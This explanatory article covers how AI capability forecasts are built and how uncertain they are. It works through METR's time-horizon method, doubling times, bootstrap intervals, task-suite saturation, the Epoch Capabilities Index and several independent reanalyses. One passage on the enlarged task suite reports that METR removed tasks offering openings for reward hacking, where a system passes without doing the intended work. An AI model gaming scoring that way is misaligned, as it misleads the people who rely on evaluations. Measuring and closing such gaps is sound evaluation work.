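# Communicating Uncertainty in Forecasts of AI Capability: Trends, Doubling Times, Projected Dates and Transfer to Real Work

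## The four claims inside a capability forecast

A forecast of AI capability is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do at some later date. Forecasters have based these predictions on the computing power used in training, surveys of experts, and test results. To forecast from test results, a research group gives the same tasks to successive AI systems, plots the results against the systems' release dates and extends the line. The best-known results come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR reports a system's ability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time.

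*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News article that the radio station Coast FM republished, summarizes METR's result for a general audience as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. A reader can take four claims from this summary, and each needs its own evidence.

- The existence claim is that a measured capability has been growing in a regular way. Here, METR's measurements of systems released since 2019 lie close to a steady growth curve.
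- The rate claim is about how fast the capability grows, usually given as a doubling time. Here it is seven months.
- The projection claim is that AI will reach a given level by a given date if some growth pattern holds. The article names no date, but anyone can multiply a doubling time forward. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, did so themselves. On their trend, AI systems would have an even chance at month-long software tasks at some point between late 2028 and early 2031.
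- The transfer claim is that results on test tasks carry over to other tasks or to real work. The plain words "AI" and "good" bring it in unannounced, since METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The rate claim depends on the existence claim, and the projection claim depends on both, plus some reason to expect the pattern to last. The transfer claim can be false whether or not the other three are true.

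Growth can be regular even when its rate is uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR enlarged its set of tasks, the upward trend since 2023 remained, but the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Even a well-measured rate may not be enough to project a date. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found four growth curves that fit the existing data equally well but diverge when extended. A projection could also prove accurate on METR's tasks while AI remained much weaker at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this is already the case. In its comparison, time horizons at 80% success estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the one implied by OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than the one implied by Google's. Naam converted scores from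 a different index to get the benchmark estimates, so the exact multiples are less reliable than the direction of the gap.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and timing them on a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files most likely holds a password. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. The people generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR discards their failed attempts and uses the geometric mean of the successful ones as the task's human baseline. The geometric mean is an average on a scale of ratios, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks METR has no usable baseline and uses an expert's estimate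 instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, puts the share of such tasks at 29% of 228.

Next, the AI system attempts each task several times (currently six at METR), and a scoring program determines whether each run succeeded. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, so partial progress usually counts as failure. The time the AI takes does not enter the calculation.

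The third step is to fit a curve that links success to human time:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the probability that the AI succeeds on a task of that length. The fraction on the left is the odds of success, which are 4 when *p* is 80% and 1 when *p* is 50%. The natural logarithm of the odds is zero at even chances and has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on this scale can never produce a probability above 1. The number *a* is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much the log-odds drop each time the task length doubles. The model is fitted by logistic regression, which finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to tasks that are closely related to many others in the suite.

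The last step is to read off the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen probability. Setting *p* to 0.5 makes the left side zero, and setting it to 0.8 makes it log 4, or about 1.39:

$$t_{50} = 2^{a/b} \qquad\qquad t_{80} = 2^{(a-\log 4)/b}$$

Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of five lengths, and an AI system attempts every task ten times.

| Human time *t* | log₂ *t* | Successes in 100 runs | Odds | Log-odds |
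|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 | 94 | 15.7 | 2.75 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 256 minutes | 8 | 20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 1,024 minutes | 10 | 6 | 0.064 | −2.75 |

Each step down the table adds two doublings of task length and lowers the log-odds by about 1.4, so *b* is about 0.7. The log-odds reach zero at log₂ *t* = 6, so *a* is about 4.2. The 50% horizon is then 2⁶ = 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Both horizons describe the same system on the same data, so a horizon quoted without its success rate is incomplete.

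The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who has never seen the project before. It is not the time for which an AI can work alone, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

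Nguyen and Fithian give a more general definition that doesn't require a logistic curve. For any AI and pool of tasks where the AI's chance of success falls steadily as human time rises, the horizon at probability *q* is the human time at which that chance equals *q*. A time horizon therefore depends on both the AI system and the pool of tasks. The same system has a different horizon on legal work or video editing, if it has a meaningful one there at all.

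### From a straight line to a doubling time

On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to twenty. If a horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months

$$H = H_0 \cdot 2^{m/D} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \log_2 H = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{m}{D}$$

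The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope 1/*D*. To get the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line, and inverts the slope. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not push the points toward a line. Kwa and colleagues found that the points lie near one anyway, which is the main support for the existence claim.

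Yearly growth is hard to judge from a doubling time because the yearly factor is 2 raised to the power 12/*D*, where *D* is the doubling time in months. A doubling time of 7 months gives a yearly factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. A doubling time of 3.6 months, the pace estimated from METR's original suite for systems released since 2024, gives 2^3.33, or about 10. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. Over three years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 35 at the slower pace and about 1,000 at the faster one. A horizon of one hour would take a little over four years to reach a working month (167 hours) at the slower pace, and a little over two at the faster.

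A forecast's doubling time refers to the length of the time horizon. Inferring that a model with twice the horizon is "twice as good" is shaky, because equal distances on the axis may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

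The number of tasks is small, particularly at the difficult end. Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI, so the results depend heavily on which tasks are in the suite. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted just 14 tasks in the length range that mattered for the leading systems of the day and pointed out that one or two extra successes there would noticeably raise a system's horizon. Running the AI more often on the same tasks adds limited information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. In METR's data 83% were, so a sixth run mostly repeats the results of the first five.

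A sample of unusually easy tasks distorts the horizons more than the doubling time. It lengthens the horizon of every system that attempts them, which raises the trend line without changing its slope much. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the doubling time more than any single horizon. The doubling time also matters more for projected dates, as their arithmetic shows. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, they put a one-month horizon eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

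Human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, and the times for the rest are estimates. This uncertainty also affects horizons more than doubling times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried it through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that grows with task length, however, could distort the trend's slope and therefore the doubling time. This could happen if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

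The horizon also depends on the statistical model, the curve used to turn successes and failures into a horizon. The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount. Other curves drop that assumption and give somewhat different horizons from the same data. The 80% horizon is more sensitive to this choice than the 50% horizon because, according to a March 2026 note for METR, it equals the 50% horizon multiplied by a factor that depends only on the steepness of the fitted curve.

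Once every system has a horizon, an analyst has to decide separately which years to include and whether to fit an exponential trend, which has a constant doubling time, or a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The two curves can be almost impossible to tell apart within the observed period but diverge after it, so the choice of shape affects the projection claim far more than the existence claim.

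The gap between tests and work is the hardest of these to quantify. Kwa and colleagues list ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary jobs: a program does the scoring, no other people or agents take part, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and the environment changes little unless the AI acts on it. Progress may also be fastest on tasks like these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models directly on such tasks. METR tried more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom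 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What an error bar covers

METR publishes its horizons and doubling times with 95% confidence intervals, the error bars on its chart. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, if repeated many times, would capture the true value 95% of the time, given the model's assumptions. This is not the probability that the true value lies inside one particular bar, though people often read it that way.

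METR has only one set of results, so it simulates the repetitions with a bootstrap. In the invented example above, the analyst would draw 50 tasks at random from the suite of 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks would appear two or three times and others not at all. Refitting the curve to this resampled suite might give a horizon of 55 minutes, and the next draw might give 78. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the horizons would form the interval. METR instead redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within the families, then runs within the tasks. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times.

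Such an interval covers chance variation in the sampling of tasks and runs. METR describes it as showing how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same pool as the old ones, and METR believes the tasks it added in January 2026 had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The interval can still be wide, running from just under three hours to just over twelve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

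The error bar does not include the rest of the uncertainty. The bootstrap treats every human time as exact and fits a logistic curve to every resample. Some of the horizons that Nguyen and Fithian got from a more flexible curve fall outside METR's published intervals, which would rarely happen if the intervals accounted for the choice of model.

The omission is larger for projected dates. When Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would be able to do one-month tasks, they added to the ordinary bootstrap by resampling the set of AI systems, adding noise to the human times and varying the settings of the fit. Their 80% interval was only about two years wide. They warned that it did not account for future changes in the trend or the gap between their tasks and real ones, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty." Readers who see the interval but miss the warning will be far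 more confident in the date than the researchers were.

### Who relies on these forecasts, and for what

METR produces the measurements, and others, such as independent statisticians and forecasting groups, build on them. One of these groups is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The measurements also reach a much larger audience. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, describes investors and AI researchers studying METR's chart closely and chief executives changing strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. Nguyen and Fithian note that the chart also helped stir up campaigns to slow AI development, whose advocates include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

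Different decisions depend on different claims being true. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company meets when AI capabilities advance, or look set to advance, at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed it. That argument depends on a rate of progress, and it could be settled without agreement on any projected date. A legislature that wants rules in place before some capability arrives needs the projection claim. An executive who plans to cut a department needs the transfer claim for that department's work, and a doubling time on software puzzles provides very little evidence for that claim.

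When one number stands for all four claims, people tend to accept or reject them together. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. Others make the opposite mistake. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers worked 19% slower with AI tools, and according to The Star, sceptics took this as proof that the revolution in AI coding was mostly hype. The trial was evidence about transfer for particular developers using the tools of early 2025, and had no bearing on whether time horizons were growing or how fast.

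## Benchmark measurements of the trend and their error bars

METR has published three rounds of time-horizon measurements: the original paper in March 2025, an update with a larger task suite in January 2026, and another with much longer tasks in November 2026. Each round found steady growth, but the estimated rate has changed from one to the next, partly because METR changed the tasks.

### The original trend, 2019 to 2025

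The original suite had 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of them from HCAST, a collection of software, cybersecurity, machine learning and reasoning problems that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the system fixes a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and in a 56-minute task, it writes a script to convert data between two formats, using only examples as a guide. Another seven tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

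METR's researchers wrote the remaining 66 tasks, which take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR needed them to measure systems released before 2023, which could do very little that takes a person a minute or more. The researchers finished writing these tasks before they saw any AI attempt them, so they could not tailor the tasks to what AI does well.

METR based its human times on more than 800 timed attempts, which totaled 2,529 hours and covered most of the tasks. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Every task had at least one successful attempt, but METR left many of these first successes out of the baselines because its own staff had made them or had worked under different conditions.

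Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading systems released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best system at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. When METR added later systems to the same chart, the doubling time was 196 days (about six and a half months), with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223 days.

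Several checks support the claim that the trend exists. METR compared the exponential trend with a linear one and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted the data through March 2025 much better than either. METR saw no sign of growth slowing, so it did not adopt an S-shaped curve. When data cover only the lower half of an S-shaped curve, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of its ceiling. The trend at 80% success was also similar, although those horizons were about five times shorter.

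Kwa and colleagues also measured the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 alone, without the 66 short tasks, and found it was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. This check matters because the early points on the long trend line depend on one-step questions, such as which of four files is a shell script, while the later points depend on projects lasting hours. If the two kinds of task had given different slopes, the straight line could have been an artifact of combining them.

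### Similar systems on a larger suite

In January 2026 METR ran many of the same AI systems on a changed set of tasks, which is the most direct test so far of how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, which brought the suite to 228 tasks. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking, in which a system passes without doing the intended work.

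The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the original 14 but only five of the 31, so the share of these tasks with a measured human time fell from 43% to 16%. The share across the whole suite is about 71%, by Nguyen and Fithian's count. Measured times are therefore scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest systems.

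METR changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran some systems on both versions to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. Two of five systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly better with the old software on the old tasks. On the new suite, the software made almost no difference. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

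These changes were large for some systems. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. The trend line became steeper because horizons fell for the older systems and rose for the newer ones.

| Systems released | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6× |
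| Since 2019 | Enlarged, with original estimates for the earliest systems | 197 days | not given | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | not given | 10× |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | not given | 17× |

The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the first three points are identical in both versions of the trend and limit how much the fitted line can change.

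The case for a recent speed-up depends more on the task suite. With the original suite, the interval for systems released since 2023 overlaps heavily with the interval for the whole period, so chance could reasonably explain the difference. With the enlarged suite, the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days, just below the start of the original suite's interval for the whole period. This makes chance a less plausible explanation, provided that the new mix of tasks measures capability at least as well as the old one.

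The figures for systems released since 2024 are the least certain, because they come from few systems. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, counted six data points behind METR's first suggestion that growth had sped up in 2024. The post took a newer doubling-time estimate of about three and a half months as confirmation of the speed-up, though it said the choice of tasks might explain it. With so few points, the trend also depends on which systems METR has tested. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

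### What the interval means when two suites share tasks

The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the original interval of 129 to 211 days. METR cautions against concluding from this that the two suites agree, because the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were not new. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks and left 102 of those unchanged.

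If the original suite happened to contain some tasks that were unusually easy for recent systems, any of those tasks that METR kept would skew the second estimate in the same way as the first. The errors in the two estimates would partly match, so the estimates should be closer together than two independent ones would be.

The size of the effect can be worked out roughly. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates, meaning the typical size of their chance errors, and *r* is the correlation between those errors, then the standard error of the difference is

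$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2}$$

The published intervals imply standard errors of about 21 days for the original suite and 14 for the enlarged one. If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, *r* would be zero and the difference between the estimates would have a standard error of about 25 days, so the actual gap of 34 days would be unremarkable. If *r* were 0.5, the standard error would be about 18 days, and the gap would be nearly twice that. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but any positive correlation makes the gap harder to attribute to chance. This fits METR's view that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty.

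Comparisons between two AI systems are more precise when both attempt the same tasks, because an unusually easy task helps both and much of the error cancels out. One system can therefore be clearly better than the other even when their intervals overlap.

### How saturation widens the intervals

A task suite is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer show which is better. This is a particular problem for time horizons, because once a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is longer than any task in the data and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original results mostly took people eight hours or less.

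Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of eight hours each. If 80% horizons are one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, the slope *b* in METR's formula is about 0.6. A system that solves 10 of the 20 then has a 50% horizon of eight hours. The horizon rises to 13 hours for 12 successes, 21 for 14, 40 for 16 and about 100 for 18. Two more successes add five hours at the start of this range and 60 at the end, so luck on a couple of tasks near the ceiling can more than double the result. This is also why the upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end.

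METR's published intervals show this happening to successive systems.

| System | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 56 min | 28 min – 1 h 34 min | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min – 21 h 8 min | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
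| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | about 12 h | 5.3 h – 66 h | 12.5 |

Adding more long tasks to the suite made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise. But Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had as wide an interval on the enlarged suite as Opus 4.5 had on the original one.

In February 2026, METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. By 5 March the estimate was about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports it with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The AI system had not changed, but on 3 March METR had corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be, and the timing suggests that this correction caused the drop. The revision of about two and a half hours is small compared with an interval about 60 hours wide. The choice of tasks has a larger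 effect than this correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the system's 50% horizon by 40%.

Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally and also looks at the individual tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Results like these are good evidence that the system could do some day-long software tasks, and so that the capability was still growing, but much weaker evidence of how fast it was growing. A horizon of 5.3 hours would mean that Opus 4.6 had barely improved on the central estimate for Opus 4.5, whereas a horizon of 66 hours would mean more than three and a half doublings in two and a half months.

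In May 2026 METR added a first result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Above that level, a saturated suite can provide a lower bound on a system's horizon but not a reliable estimate.

One way around the problem would be to report the horizon at a higher success rate, which is shorter and falls in a range where METR has many tasks. The 80% horizon already does this to some extent. METR has decided against a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter much more, because if a scoring error made one task in a hundred impossible to pass, even a perfect system could not score above 99%.

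The other way is to write longer tasks, but timing attempts at them takes many hours. Timing one successful attempt at each of 31 week-long tasks would take 1,240 hours. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in 2025, and the failures took as long as the successes, the total would be about 2,480 hours, nearly as many as METR used for its entire original suite.

Suitable long tasks may also be hard to find, because METR wants each one to be a single piece of work that people could not easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra points out that most software projects of several months can be divided among a team, and may be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, human working time becomes a poorer measure of difficulty as tasks get longer. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed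 instead using the calendar time that a large team would need.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to saturation by adding tasks that, by its estimate, would take people far longer than those in the original suite, plus some more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review). The exponential trend continued. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a Paktechstan article that draws on The Information, that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of task that leading systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

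These results strengthen the claim that the trend exists. The trend apparently did not bend when METR tested the leading systems on longer tasks, at least on tasks with answers that a program can check. A bend had been possible because, by the spring, the old suite's tasks were too short to test those systems properly.

The 3.6 months is harder to interpret, because whether it looks like an acceleration depends on which earlier figure it is compared with. Both articles say that the original plot showed a doubling about every four months, which is close to the January 2026 estimate of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for systems released since 2023. The March 2025 paper gave seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like growth at nearly double the speed when compared with seven months, and like a slight acceleration when compared with four. It looks like a slowdown when compared with the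 89 days that METR estimated in January for systems released since 2024, since 3.6 months is about 110 days. All of these comparisons mix different tasks, and some also mix different periods, so none of them shows by itself that AI progress has sped up or slowed down. To show that, an analyst would have to compare two periods using the same suite, or retest the same systems on both suites, as METR did in January.

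Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimated task difficulty and timed people. Difficulty estimates matter more in this update than in earlier ones, because a claim about week-long work is only as reliable as the estimate that the work takes a week. When people have been timed on the short tasks but experts have guessed how long the others take, the error could grow with task length, which would distort the doubling time too. The update's full title includes the warning that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure."

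### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids the need for human times altogether. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines the scores of AI models on many existing benchmarks into one number. Few benchmarks remain useful for long, since the best models soon score close to 100%, and old models score close to zero on the new ones. The index links them through models that have taken several, much as an examiner can compare two students who sat different papers if enough other students sat both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on a single scale in this way. In simplified form, the expected score *s* of a model on a benchmark is

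$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha\,(C - D)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

METR's formula can be rewritten in almost the same form, as *b* (log₂ *t*₅₀ − log₂ *t*), with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. METR determines difficulty before it fits the curve, by timing people or estimating how long they would take. Epoch infers difficulty from the AI scores themselves, using item response theory, a method from educational testing.

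As a result, the index has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves *C* − *D* unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty doubles and every *α* halves. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 15 points a year is meaningful only under that convention, but a claim that AI gains points twice as fast as before doesn't depend on it, because the ratio of the two rates is the same on any scale Epoch could choose.

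People sometimes convert index points into time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, 24 points above GPT-5. Starting from METR's 214 minutes for GPT-5, that would be a horizon of about 99 hours at five points per doubling, 57 hours at six and 228 hours at four. Epoch described the ratio as approximate, and even this small range of ratios produces a fourfold range of horizons, so horizons converted from index scores, like those in Naam's comparison, need wide error margins.

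The index supports the existence claim much more broadly than METR's chart does, because it includes more kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which gives some justification for combining the results into a single number. But part of this agreement may come from newer models being better at everything, which would make any two benchmarks rank models alike even if they measured largely unrelated abilities.

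The index also has sources of error. Developers can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and some of the scores come from developers, who may choose which ones to publish. To limit these problems, Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent results. It requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. Because Epoch fits all the results jointly, a model's score can shift when Epoch adds results for other models. In 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents this as a better-justified way to estimate uncertainty and to compare models directly.

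In November 2026 METR used the index to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement), capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. This is a ratio of two slopes, so it does not depend on where Epoch put its fixed points. The interval excludes 1, so on the study's assumptions progress had accelerated, though by an uncertain amount.

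The ratio also depends on the assumption that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Epoch designed the scale with this in mind, but the scores alone can't confirm it. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. On this argument, benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. If the scale were stretched at the top, steady progress would look like acceleration. The post suggests that a flaw of this kind, shared by the index and METR's horizons, could explain the apparent speed-up in both in 2024.

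The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both depend on tests with clear right answers, and developers train directly for such tests. Epoch AI found no matching acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark. This might be because recent training had focused less on that benchmark's format, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change.

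The objection weakens the claim that AI has improved much less, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models. METR's doubling time refers to hours of human work, so it keeps a definite meaning even if each doubling represents a different amount of ability. A slope on the Epoch index has no such outside reference, so a claim that the slope has doubled depends on the assumption that every point on the index represents the same amount of ability.

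## Reanalyses of the same data: what changes and what does not

METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so other people can change one assumption at a time and see which results change. Four such reanalyses appeared in 2026. In a March note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tried other curves for turning successes and failures into a horizon. Jonas Moss let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and compared several shapes of trend. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and ErnestScribbler did not treat human times as exact. Because all four used METR's tasks, they can show whether a result depends on the calculation, but a flaw in the choice of tasks would affect all of them.

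### The curve between success and task length

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software scored each curve by how probable it made the observed results, minus a penalty that grew with the square of the slope *b*, so it favored flatter curves. This penalty was METR's regularization mistake. Barry saw no good reason to push slopes toward zero, where task length would make no difference.

A flatter curve widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose a system succeeds at 70% of four-hour tasks. If *b* is 0.8, the curve reaches 50% at 8.3 hours and 80% at 2.5 hours. If *b* is 0.6, it reaches 50% at 10.6 hours and 80% at 2.1 hours. The error therefore made the 50% horizons of the strongest systems too long and 80% horizons generally too short. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. Earlier systems' 50% horizons changed less, though some of their 80% horizons changed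 more.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve too. A steep logistic curve gives a strong system almost no chance of failing a one-minute task, but real systems occasionally fail one. A failure lowers the log-likelihood, which the fit maximizes, by 6.9 if the curve gives that failure a probability of 0.1%, but by only 2.3 if the probability is 10%. A few such failures are enough to make a flatter curve the better fit.

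Barry demonstrated the effect by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record is strictly better than the real one, the system's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR had acknowledged in a January note that, similarly, a system can end up with a shorter 80% horizon after improving on tasks it solves 20% of the time. Among METR's reasons for keeping the simple curve were that the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought and that it wanted a method people could easily understand.

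Barry tried eleven alternative methods. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carried some risk of failure. Another used a curve from survival analysis, with failure in place of death. Several assumed no formula and followed the average success rate at each task length. The reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Estimates for other systems were less sensitive to the method, because more of METR's tasks were near the limit of what those systems could do.

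To compare the curves, Barry removed one family of similar tasks from a system's results, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems predicted them best. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently added more noise than information. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours instead of 12.

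A shared slope also changes what the 80% trend can tell readers. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on *b*:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = 2^{-(\log 4)/b}$$

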